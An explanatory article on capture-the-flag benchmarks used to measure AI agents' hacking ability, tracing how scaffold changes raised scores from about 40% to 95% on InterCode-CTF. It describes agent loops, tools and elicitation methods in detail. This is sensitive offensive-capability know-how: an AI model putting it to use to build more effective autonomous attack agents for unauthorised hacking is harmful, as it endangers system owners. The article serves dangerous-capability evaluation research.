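# Capture-the-flag hacking benchmarks and the simple agents that saturated them

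## What is a capture-the-flag benchmark?

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security contest. The organisers build programs, files or websites with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind each weakness. A competitor who exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it to the scoring system as proof. Teams first played capture the flag in the 1990s at the hacker conference DEF CON. Schools, universities and employers now use it for teaching and recruitment.

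A CTF benchmark is a fixed set of these challenges that researchers give to an AI system instead of a human team. The score is the share of challenges for which the system finds the flag. AI companies, government institutes and academics use these scores to estimate how much hacking a language model (a program such as GPT-4 that generates text and code) can do by itself. Some of the first published scores were low, but other researchers later got far higher scores on the same challenges, partly by changing the software around the model.

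### Challenges and flags

Contests come in two main formats. In an attack-defence contest, each team protects its own systems while attacking the other teams' systems. In a jeopardy contest, teams work through a list of separate challenges worth different numbers of points. AI benchmarks use jeopardy-style challenges because each can be run on its own and has a single correct answer.

Organisers sort challenges by the skill they require, and *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) describes the usual categories. In cryptography challenges, the solver uses a flaw in the encryption to recover an encrypted message. Forensics challenges imitate a criminal investigation, in which the solver must find what is hidden in a damaged file or a recording of network traffic. In reverse engineering, the solver must work out what a program does without its source code. Binary exploitation, which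 players call "pwn", means giving a running program input that corrupts its memory and lets the solver control it. Web exploitation is similar, but the target is a website. Contests for beginners add a general skills category, with tasks as simple as searching a file for a word.

*Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, shows an AI system solving a forensics challenge from start to finish without attacking anyone's computer. The system receives a compressed copy of a disk, the name of a text file somewhere on it, and a hint that a free toolkit for examining disks may help. It uses five commands to unpack the copy, check that the toolkit is installed, list the sections of the disk, search the main section for the file name, and print the file using the location number that the search returned. The file contains the flag, which the system then submits.

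### From contest to benchmark

Researchers run each AI system in a container, a small isolated Linux machine that they can delete and rebuild in identical form, so that every system faces the same challenge under the same conditions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into three parts: a written description of the goal, a set of starter files, and an evaluator that compares the submitted string with the stored flag. The system must not have access to the stored flag. Shao and colleagues keep it in a data file that they never show the model. When a challenge involves attacking a server, Zhang and colleagues put the real flag on the server and a dummy flag in the copy of the code they give the system.

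Scoring is then automatic, with 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else. Researchers don't have to judge whether an attack "more or less" worked, but partial progress earns no credit. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second measure based on subtasks, which are intermediate questions such as which file contains the leaked password.

Old challenges often stop working when the software they depend on changes. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and had validated 200 by the time they published. Yang and colleagues solved every challenge by hand twice, once on the contest website and once inside the container.

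Four benchmarks come up again and again in this field.

- InterCode-CTF, from Yang and colleagues, has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. A third of them test general skills, only two concern the web, and its makers needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve one.
- NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from the contest that New York University runs each year, from the 2017 to the 2023 editions. Zhang and colleagues class it as university level.
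- Cybench has 40 challenges from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and 24 hours 54 minutes for the hardest.
- The XBOW benchmark has 104 web challenges. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, commissioned them from firms of penetration testers, the professionals whom companies pay to break into their systems. XBOW reports that the most senior of five such testers solved 85% of them in 40 hours and that the others solved 59% or less.

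The human figures measure different things. The Cybench times are those of the first team to finish among hundreds or thousands, while the InterCode-CTF average comes from two authors who solved the challenges while building the benchmark. The figures still show that the InterCode-CTF challenges are short exercises and that the hardest Cybench challenges are a different kind of problem.

A benchmark can become less useful through saturation or contamination. It is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) declared InterCode-CTF saturated after their own system reached 95%. Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes the challenges or their solutions. Contest players often publish their solutions, so this is a risk for any benchmark built from past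 contests.

Contamination is hard to prove from scores alone. Shao and colleagues found that Claude 3 beat the median human team in the 2022 finals of the NYU contest but scored nothing in 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's training data ended before the 2023 event, which is consistent with contamination. But in the same study by Shao and colleagues, GPT-4 scored no points in 2022 and 300 in the 2023 qualifying round, so luck on a few challenges could explain both models' results.

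Benchmark makers take precautions anyway. Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests. XBOW commissioned original challenges, and the published files carry a canary string, a unique marker that lets AI developers recognise the files and leave them out of training (Waisman, 2024, *XBOW validation benchmarks*). This works only if developers look for the string. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) plant a new random flag before every run on the XBOW challenges. A model can't have memorised the new flag in training, but it could have memorised how to solve the challenge.

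### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To unpack a disk image, it needs other software to run that text as a command and return the result. This software is the scaffold (sometimes called a harness), and the model and scaffold together make an agent.

In the disk example, the scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the rules of the game and the task description. The model replies with a command to unpack the file. The scaffold extracts the command from the reply, runs it in the container, and adds the command and its output, including any error messages, to the record of the session. It then sends the model the longer record. These steps make up one turn. On the next turn, the model can use the output to choose a new command, and the cycle repeats until it submits the right flag or runs out of turns. Zhang and colleagues call this cycle act, execute and update,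 where "update" refers to the agent's memory. That memory is only the text the scaffold sends back, so the model can't use anything the scaffold leaves out on the next turn.

*InterCode* (2023), the paper behind the software that InterCode-CTF runs on, notes that neither humans nor agents can usually solve a CTF challenge in one go, because they have to try something, look at the result and try again.

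Somebody has to choose the settings of this loop before the first run, and research teams choose differently.

| Setting | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the model knows about the task and how it must answer | Yang and colleagues: answer only in Bash or Python code |
| Tools | Which programs and functions the agent can call | Shao and colleagues: a command line, a decompiler, a flag checker, a way to give up |
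| Turn limit | How many commands the agent can issue | Yang and colleagues: 10; Zhang and colleagues: 15 |
| History kept | How much of the session the model sees again | Zhang and colleagues: the first prompt and the last three exchanges |
| Output cut-off | How much of a command's output reaches the model | Turtayev and colleagues, first version: 500 characters |
| Time limit | When the scaffold stops a command or a whole run | Turtayev and colleagues, best version: five minutes per command |
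| Attempts | How many fresh starts the agent gets | Shao and colleagues: five |

Dhakal and colleagues also cap spending, at $0.75 per challenge in their main comparison. None of these settings measures the model's knowledge of security, but any of them can determine whether a run succeeds. Five hundred characters is about six full lines of a terminal window, so a model shown only that much would miss a clue on line nine.

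Scaffolds vary in complexity. A plain agent is one model in a loop with a command line and general instructions. Specialised systems add components for security work, such as several models with separate roles, a store of past findings, or a search procedure that tracks possible lines of attack.

### Attempts and pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a challenge in one run and fail it in the next with identical settings. Researchers therefore often let it make several attempts, each in a clean container and with no memory of earlier attempts. Pass@1 is the share of challenges that an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts.

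The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts and look for a success, but with so few runs the result depends a good deal on luck. A better way is to make more runs than k and calculate. If an agent makes n runs at a challenge and c of them succeed, the estimate for that challenge is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n without putting any back, are all failures. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, apply it to CTF challenges with 12 runs each.

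Suppose 3 of the 12 runs succeed. Then pass@1 is 3/12, or 25%. There are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to pick five runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. Calculating pass@5 from the measured 25% instead, as 1 − 0.75⁵, gives 76%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this method underestimates pass@5 on average, because errors in the measured rate don't cancel once the failure rate is raised to a power.

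The jump from 25% to 84% applies to a single challenge that the agent sometimes solves, not to a whole benchmark. If an agent always solves one of four challenges and never solves the other three, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 25%. How much extra attempts help depends on how many challenges the agent solves only some of the time.

Papers also differ in what they call pass@k. Dhakal and colleagues use the name for the number of challenges solved in at least one of k complete passes. This is the formula with n equal to k, so it estimates the same quantity with more noise.

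Pass@k is a fairer measure of a hacker's prospects against some targets than others. An attacker with a copy of a program can try to break it a hundred times, and can tell that an attempt has worked by getting the flag (or the stolen data). Wei and colleagues contrast this with live systems that lock an account after a few bad logins, where an attacker may get only one attempt.

### Two readings of a low score

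A benchmark score measures the model and the scaffold together. If an agent solves 10% of a benchmark, the model may lack the skill, or the scaffold may have kept the model from using it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The failure counts of Shao and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to separate a model's ability from the effects of its scaffold. About 37% of GPT-4's failures came from hitting the limit on rounds, exceeding the amount of text the model can take in, or failing to connect to the challenge. These can't all be attributed to the scaffold, since a model that keeps repeating itself will also use up its rounds. But a failed connection is no evidence of whether GPT-4 can hack. In a further 38% the model gave up, which it could do only because the scaffold gave it a command for that. Wei and colleagues removed the command when they reused the scaffold.

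People who assess dangerous capabilities need to know whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak scaffold. A low score from a weak model is reassuring, at least until the next model comes out, but if the scaffold is weak, the reassurance is false because anyone with access to the same model can write a better scaffold. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training to get a model to show the ability it has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. The reviewers gave that promise 75% and criticized the developer for not specifying what resources it assumed.

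The same ambiguity affects high scores. Dhakal and colleagues point out that teams often introduce a new specialised scaffold and a newer model at once, and credit the scaffold with the improvement. They propose comparing the result with a model-matched baseline, a plain agent that uses the same model and a comparable budget, and counting only the difference as the scaffold's contribution.

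## Why did early agents score low?

Between October 2023 and August 2024, researchers at Princeton, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that language models solved few capture-the-flag challenges. In September 2024 a team with a more elaborate scaffold reached 72% on InterCode-CTF. These groups used different models, scaffolds and sets of challenges, so their scores don't form a single trend.

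### The first experiment

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to ten turns on each of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges, and it solved 40. The model worked in an Ubuntu Linux container with Python, compilers and a debugger installed. The prompt described the game and included three worked examples and a warning that most challenges need several steps. It also prohibited comments or explanations alongside the code.

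| Category | Solved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 | 33 | 61% |
| Forensics | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| Reverse engineering | 7 | 27 | 26% |
| Cryptography | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Binary exploitation | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Half of the flags came from general skills, the easiest category. On the other 67 challenges GPT-4 solved 30%.

Yang and colleagues put more weight on when GPT-4 succeeded. They report that every successful run took three or four turns, including the one for submitting the flag. (The disk example in their paper takes six turns, so it may not come from the scored runs.) They concluded that when its first idea fails, GPT-4 rarely changes its approach and tends to repeat its commands with small adjustments. If that is right, a higher turn limit alone would have helped little. Still, ten turns took GPT-4 only about 30 seconds, while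 the researchers had needed up to 15 minutes for the difficult challenges.

The timing could also reflect the prompt. The 40 successes each took three or four turns and averaged 3.9, so about 36 of them took four. The one worked example that the paper prints in full also takes four turns. Yang and colleagues present the same challenge, with the same flag, among GPT-4's successes, so the model could have copied at least that answer from its prompt.

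The paper includes transcripts of two failures, and the scaffold may have contributed to both. In the first, GPT-4 had to find a password and enter it into a small program. It found the password on its second turn but, according to Yang and colleagues, failed to enter it correctly. The program is written to display a password prompt and then print a message whether the answer is right or wrong, but the recorded output contains only the password. This is what one would expect if the scaffold had run the first half of GPT-4's command, which prints the password, and ignored the second half, which starts the program. GPT-4 then submitted the password as if it were the flag and spent its remaining turns repeating itself.

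In the second failure, GPT-4 had to unscramble a password from a program's source code. It correctly chose to use a script, but on one turn it wrote ordinary sentences instead of a command, and the scaffold returned nothing. It then tried to run a script it hadn't written yet, and the script it finally wrote contained a syntax error. The syntax error was GPT-4's fault. It is less clear whether GPT-4 or the prompt was to blame for the wasted turn. Language models do much of their reasoning in the text they write, but this prompt allowed only commands, so GPT-4 had nowhere to note that an approach had failed.

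Yang and colleagues also tried weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open models Vicuna-13B and StarChat-16B, but didn't score them because the models didn't consistently reply in code that the scaffold could read.

In the abstract, Yang and colleagues conclude that language agents have rudimentary security knowledge but can't perform multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box". The qualifier matters because they had tested one model with one simple prompt, so this first low score might have been too low. They suggested adding tools such as a web browser, trying other models and reasoning frameworks, and letting several agents work as a team.

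### Google DeepMind's lower score

Google came to a similar view of its own models. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes giving them a Bash shell (a standard Linux command line) and a range of CTF challenges. The strongest models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested models on InterCode-CTF. The best model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, solved 24 of 81 challenges, again through a Bash shell. Turtayev and colleagues took the study to suggest that models had little ability to exploit software weaknesses.

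The total was 81 instead of 100 because the DeepMind team left out some challenges, many of which depend on the internet. One that GPT-4 solved in 2023 begins with a connection to a picoCTF server, and a benchmark can't rely on a contest keeping its servers running. It isn't clear exactly how many challenges the team dropped. According to the documentation for *InterCode* in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, the DeepMind paper gives 19 exclusions in its main text and 26 in its appendix. Turtayev and colleagues' account of the same exclusions adds up to 22. The 24 solved challenges come to 30%, 31% or 32% depending on the count, so the discrepancy barely affects the score. A comparison with GPT-4's 40 out of 100 is less exact because the two models were tested on different sets of challenges.

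The challenges were not especially hard. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a later family of open models, used InterCode-CTF alongside Google's own CTF suite and a challenge based on the training site Hack The Box, and described InterCode-CTF as the easiest of the three.

According to Turtayev and colleagues' summary of the DeepMind study, agents often knew the correct action but didn't rank it first. An ordinary scaffold runs only one command per turn, so if the right one is the model's second or third choice, the agent will usually go wrong on that turn, although it might succeed on another run. A low score in a single run therefore partly measures how the scaffold picks commands, not just what the model knows. It also reflects a real weakness, since a skilled person would have put the right command first.

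### Low scores with generous limits

The low scores in OpenAI's tests are harder to explain by a lack of turns or attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), the model's safety report, gave results for 172 CTF challenges at high-school, university and professional level. GPT-4o worked in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt and ten attempts per challenge. It solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

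This was three times as many turns as GPT-4 had on InterCode-CTF, and GPT-4o also had better tools and nine more attempts. If early agents had failed only because they ran out of turns or had bad luck, GPT-4o should have done well. But it failed all ten attempts on every university-level challenge. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a challenge per attempt would fail ten times in a row only about 11% of the time, so GPT-4o's chance per attempt must have been small on nearly all of these challenges. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence against the simplest weak-scaffold explanation, at least for harder challenges.

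A scaffold with generous limits can still be poor in other ways. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code. It failed when it didn't switch strategies, missed a key insight, carried out a plan badly or printed large files that filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The first three look like weaknesses of the model, though a different prompt might have helped. A scaffold can easily prevent the last by cutting off long outputs before they reach the model. OpenAI doesn't say what share of failures each problem caused.

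OpenAI's challenges also differed from those in InterCode-CTF. In their first scaffold, with ten turns and the 500-character cut-off, Turtayev and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 85 InterCode-CTF challenges, and it solved 43, or about half, in ten attempts. The same model solved only 19% of OpenAI's high-school set with more turns and better tools, so either that set was harder or something else in OpenAI's scaffold was probably worse.

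The mix of categories may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's 172 challenges covered web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography, but not general skills or forensics. In the original experiment, GPT-4 solved 40 challenges, 27 of them in those two categories. It solved 13 of 52 (25%) in the other four. Turtayev and colleagues list the GPT-4o card among the research that their own high score contradicts, but that is too strong, because the two scores come from different sets of challenges.

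OpenAI's later system cards show how much its own figures could change. The *o1 System Card* of September 2024 covers o1-preview, the first of a series of models trained to reason at length before answering. In December, OpenAI (2024) published new figures for o1-preview alongside those for the finished o1. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* followed in February 2025.

| Model and date of the figures | Rounds | Attempts | High school | University | Professional |
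|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 30 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, near-final version, September 2024 | 60 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version, September 2024 | 60 | 12 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, December 2024 | 60 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, December 2024 | 60 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | not given | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |

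Between September and December, o1-preview's score on the university challenges rose from 0% to 25%. OpenAI calls the differences from the earlier card slight and attributes them to "updated evaluation methodology", but doesn't say what it updated. It may have improved the scaffold, or repaired or replaced some challenges. The university set was also much smaller than the professional one, so a few extra flags would have raised the percentage a lot. Whatever the reason, a score of zero after twelve attempts of 60 rounds each didn't mean the model couldn't solve university-level challenges.

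Faults in the test environment can lower scores too. In one of the September runs, the server that o1-preview was supposed to attack never started, because of a bug in OpenAI's test software.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found more direct evidence about scaffolds, which OpenAI included in both o1 cards. METR's tasks aren't CTF challenges, but they have included cybersecurity as well as software engineering and machine learning. With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It roughly caught up after METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among several options at each step. This is a natural fix for a model that can generate the right action but doesn't rank it first. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so a scaffold that suits one model may hold another back.

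Even after tailoring the scaffold, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures in its tests were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. If a similar share of the failures in OpenAI's CTF tests were spurious, the published scores were far too low, but nobody has reported a comparable count for those tests.

OpenAI described its risk evaluations as a lower bound in the December card, and warned in the GPT-4.5 card that additional scaffolding or better elicitation could substantially raise performance. Both times, it still used the scores to support a low rating for cybersecurity risk. By August 2025, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the high-school challenges because they had become too easy to give useful information about risk. By then the models were newer and the tests had changed, so this doesn't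 show how much more GPT-4o could have done in 2024.

### EnIGMA and interactive tools

Abramovich and colleagues focused on improving the scaffold. Their agent, EnIGMA, released in September 2024, solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges. They credited the result to what they call interactive agent tools.

These tools deal with a limitation of the basic agent loop, in which the model sees nothing until a command finishes. Some programs that hackers use stay open and wait for the next instruction, such as a connection to a remote server or a debugger, which pauses a running program so the user can inspect it. In a basic loop, such a program can leave the scaffold waiting until it times out. The agent can sometimes write a script that sends all the instructions at once, but then it has to choose them before seeing any replies.

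EnIGMA keeps these sessions open between turns, so the agent can send one instruction, read the answer and then decide on the next. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reproduces EnIGMA's list of commands, which includes commands to connect to a server, send it a line of text and set a breakpoint, the place where a debugger should pause a program. EnIGMA also has a command for decompiling, which turns a finished program back into something close to readable source code, and it inherits tools from SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering.

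Two other features of EnIGMA may have affected its scores. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that EnIGMA capped spending on each challenge at $3 instead of limiting the number of turns, so cheaper models could take more turns. EnIGMA also used a language model to summarise long outputs, which addresses the problem with large files that OpenAI had seen with GPT-4o. *Cyber-Zero* replaced this with a simpler summariser because decompiled programs could be too long for some models' context windows.

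Better tools for examining programs can't explain the whole rise from 40 to 72. Debuggers and decompilers mainly help with reverse engineering and binary exploitation, which make up 31 of the 100 challenges, and GPT-4 had already solved seven of those. Even if EnIGMA had kept all of GPT-4's successes and solved every remaining challenge in these two categories, it would have reached only 64. At least eight of the new flags must therefore have come from other categories. The server connection, the larger budget or the choice of model may have helped with some of them.

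This scaffold's score depends heavily on the model. Zhuo and colleagues note that systems such as EnIGMA do well only with leading commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built a modified version, EnIGMA+, with a limit of 40 turns, and ran open models on the 91 InterCode-CTF challenges that they could still set up, with one attempt each. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 34% and 68%, and a small model trained for software engineering solved none of the challenges. All three scored lower than the original EnIGMA.

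Training a model to work in the scaffold also raised scores. Zhuo and colleagues trained open models on thousands of imitation CTF sessions, which they created from published solutions to contests that the benchmarks don't draw on. Qwen3-32B's score on InterCode-CTF rose from 66% to 82% with no change to its tools. Some of that gain may come from new security knowledge and some from practice in using the scaffold.

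A model may not use a special tool even when it is offered one. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* gives this warning about the EnIGMA commands, which its researchers gave to models while collecting training data. Turtayev and colleagues also note that neither their own work nor the EnIGMA paper settles whether models had seen some of the challenges in training.

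They also disputed that a strong score requires interactive tools. They did not allow their plain agent to use any, and in December 2024, less than three months after EnIGMA, it beat EnIGMA's result.

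## How did a plain agent reach 95%?

In late 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, took the scaffold from the first InterCode-CTF experiment and improved it piece by piece. Their final agent solved 81 of 85 challenges, with up to five attempts at each. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), by team members Petrov and Volkov, later put the work at five weeks. The team's precedent was Project Naptime, in which Google's Project Zero security team modified the agent for Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests and raised the scores from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption.

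### Repairing the old scaffold

The team began with a scaffold much like the original. The model had ten turns and saw the task description plus its last five commands and their outputs, with each output cut off at 500 characters. In one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 challenges. It had also found 40 flags in 2023, when the benchmark still had 100 challenges, so a second team had now reproduced the original result. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 49. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released more than a year after GPT-4, solved only 26.

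When a newer model from the same company does so much worse, the scaffold may not suit it. This scaffold also limited the model's context to five outputs of 500 characters each, roughly a page of text. By the seventh turn, that context no longer included the first turn, when an agent often lists the files it has to work with.

After reading the logs, the team gave the model its complete history of commands and outputs, but capped each output at 3,500 characters because about a tenth were too long for the model's context window. On its twelfth turn, the model could now receive up to 38,500 characters of earlier output, about 15 times as much as before.

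The turn limit was raised from 10 to 12 because agents often found a flag but had no turn left to submit it. Under the old limit, those runs counted as failed hacks.

The original scaffold had to extract a command from whatever text the model wrote. The team next switched to structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes the model reply in fixed fields. GPT-4o then did better at submitting flags in the correct format, writing valid commands and running Python code. Similar problems may have occurred in both of the failed GPT-4 runs that Yang and colleagues published in 2023.

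They also moved the agent to Kali Linux and installed the programs and Python packages that the model had tried to use. These included tools for reading hidden details in image files, examining network traffic and recovering passwords for compressed files. They added RsaCtfTool, a program popular with contest players that tries known attacks on RSA, a common encryption method. The agent's loop and prompts were plain, but it worked on a machine set up much like a contest player's.

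The team banned interactive tools, such as the text editors vim and nano, to keep the system simple and reliable. GPT-4o created and edited files with ordinary commands instead.

The team doesn't report a score for the repaired scaffold from before they changed the loop, so the design history doesn't show how much the repairs alone helped.

### Four ways to run the loop

The first new design was Plan&Solve. CTF descriptions tend to be cryptic and often don't mention which files matter, so the scaffold lists the files before the model does anything. The model then writes a plan using the description and the file list. On each turn, it chooses a command based on the plan and the outputs so far. A second plan helped in early tests, so the scaffold prompts the model for one before the sixth turn, when command outputs are available as well as file names. Plan&Solve solved 56 challenges in one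 attempt.

The second design was ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a method from 2022. On every turn, the model writes a short thought about the task and the latest output, chooses a command based on that thought, and receives the output. It doesn't make an overall plan. In the first version, GPT-4o wrote both the thoughts and the commands and had ten turns per challenge, two fewer than in the previous experiment. It solved 71 challenges (83%) with one attempt at each.

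The same model had solved 26 challenges with the baseline scaffold, also in one attempt of ten turns. The written thoughts and the repairs together therefore added 45 solved challenges without a stronger model, more turns or more attempts.

ReAct&Plan combines the two designs. GPT-4o still writes the thoughts and commands, but it has 30 turns, and o1-preview writes a single plan before the twelfth. The more expensive o1-preview is therefore used only on challenges that GPT-4o hasn't solved in eleven turns, and it can base its plan on the results of those turns. ReAct&Plan solved 76 challenges in one attempt and 81 in five.

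ReAct without planning solved 76 challenges in five attempts. Turtayev and colleagues credit the combination of ReAct and planning with solving three previously unsolved challenges. But they tripled the turn limit at the same time, so the extra turns may also have helped.

The team tried Tree of Thoughts last, in the hope of solving the four remaining challenges. The other designs follow one line of attack per attempt, while Tree of Thoughts explores several:

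1. The model proposes five possible commands.
2. For each one, the scaffold resets the container, repeats all the earlier commands to get back to the same point, and runs the new command.
3. An evaluator compares the five results and puts the two most promising in a queue, together with their histories.
4. If the queue grows beyond five entries, the scaffold keeps only the best two.
5. The model takes the next history from the queue and proposes five more commands.

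Tree of Thoughts solved 62 challenges in one attempt, nine fewer than the first ReAct agent, and didn't improve on ReAct&Plan. The team concluded that Tree of Thoughts adds little on such straightforward tasks and that running ReAct several times works better. One possible reason is that the evaluator has to estimate which unfinished session is going well, and many CTF challenges give little sign of progress until the flag appears. Repeated attempts don't need that estimate, because the scorer can check any flag the agent submits.

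| Design | Model | Solved in one attempt (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4o | 26 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 | 40 |
| Baseline | o1-preview | 49 |
| Plan&Solve | not stated | 56 |
| Tree of Thoughts | not stated | 62 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 71 |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for the plan | 76 |

The paper's chart of these results shows a single baseline score of 49, which matches the figure for o1-preview. Comparing it with the 71 for ReAct understates how much the new scaffold improved GPT-4o's score.

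### Why written thoughts and a full history help

A language model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the scaffold accepts only commands, the model has to go straight from the task description to a command. With ReAct, the model can first write down what it has noticed and what to do about it, and the command then depends on those notes too.

Suppose a program scrambles a password by moving the first letter one place along the alphabet, the second letter two places and so on, and then reversing the result. Each shift depends on the letter's original position, so the solver should undo the reversal before the shifts. A model that has written this down before it starts its script has one less thing to work out while writing code. In the original experiment, GPT-4 lost a turn on a challenge of this type by writing sentences where the scaffold expected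 a command, whereas ReAct provides a place for those sentences.

The idea was already available when Yang and colleagues ran the first CTF experiment. The baseline uses a strategy called Try Again, in which the model issues a command, sees the result and issues another. In 2023 *InterCode* compared Try Again with ReAct on a database question, using a model based on GPT-3.5, and noted more "context discovery, error correction, and problem solving" with ReAct.

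Turtayev and colleagues report that ReAct often solved a challenge in one or two turns. Keeping the complete history can't have helped in those runs, because the baseline kept the last five exchanges, which would have covered everything. The written thought, longer outputs, structured replies and extra programs are more likely causes of the improvement.

A complete history matters in longer sessions. An agent may find a password on turn two and need it on turn nine. If the scaffold has dropped the early turns, the model has to find the password again, and it may also repeat a decoding method that already failed.

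Keeping the full history also has a drawback, since it includes every mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents running on small language models repeat calls that have just failed. It describes ReAct as the dominant template in practice and cites evidence that history can do harm. Yang (2026) found that agents on software-engineering tasks make more errors when they retry with the failed attempt still in their history than when they start afresh. Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave an agent a mechanical puzzle and found that it succeeded up to 2.85 times as often when they degraded its observations, because it got stuck in fewer loops. The Palisade agent avoids part of this problem by starting each new attempt with an empty history and a clean container.

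Instructions to reason step by step don't always help, either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes from several countries. The institutes ran two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 79 InterCode-CTF challenges, ten times each.

| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
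| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| With chain-of-thought reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning and one worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

A statistical analysis covering both InterCode-CTF and Cybench found no significant effect of the prompt, so the small declines may be noise, and there is no sign of a gain like GPT-4o's. Many newer models write out their reasoning without being told to, which would leave little for the extra prompt to add. The gain from ReAct in 2024 may therefore have been specific to models that didn't yet do this, in a scaffold that prevented it.

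### The 81 solved challenges

ReAct&Plan had five attempts of 30 turns at each challenge, so it could run up to 150 commands, compared with ten in the 2023 experiment. Its results by category are below, next to the original ones.

| Category | GPT-4, 2023 | ReAct&Plan, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
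| Forensics | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The totals differ because the team left out 15 challenges it considered unsolvable. The paper gives the forensics score as 91%, but 10 of 12 is 83%. The counts in the table add up to 81 of 85, so the 91% is probably the mistake.

The largest gains came in reverse engineering and cryptography, where GPT-4 had solved at most about a quarter of the challenges. Solving these challenges often means reading some code and writing a short script, which suits an agent that can reason before it writes and has the right mathematical packages. The team says it saturated general skills, web exploitation, binary exploitation and reverse engineering. The claim means little for web and binary exploitation, which had only three challenges between them.

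The small number of binary exploitation challenges also weakens Turtayev and colleagues' argument that strong performance doesn't require interactive tools like EnIGMA's. Their result shows this for these 85 challenges. But debuggers and live server connections are most useful for attacking a running program, and the set had one binary exploitation challenge and none that depended on an outside server. A benchmark with more challenges of these kinds would be a better test.

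The team also developed and tested the agent on the same challenges. They installed programs that the model had looked for while attempting the challenges, and compared designs by their scores. When Wei and colleagues used InterCode-CTF in 2025, they split 90 challenges into 54 for development and 36 for testing, which shows whether an improvement carries over to challenges new to the developers. Without such a split, the 95% may somewhat overstate how well the agent would do on new picoCTF challenges. This matters less for whether GPT-4o could solve these particular challenges at all, although the team's check for contamination was inconclusive.

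### Conclusions about earlier studies

Turtayev and colleagues conclude that leading language models are better at cybersecurity than researchers had thought, and that earlier studies didn't bring out the models' full capabilities. Scores rose steadily over the weeks of work, which they take as a sign that the abilities had been "readily accessible". They say the models' hacking abilities still haven't been fully drawn out, and they call for stronger evaluations of risky capabilities.

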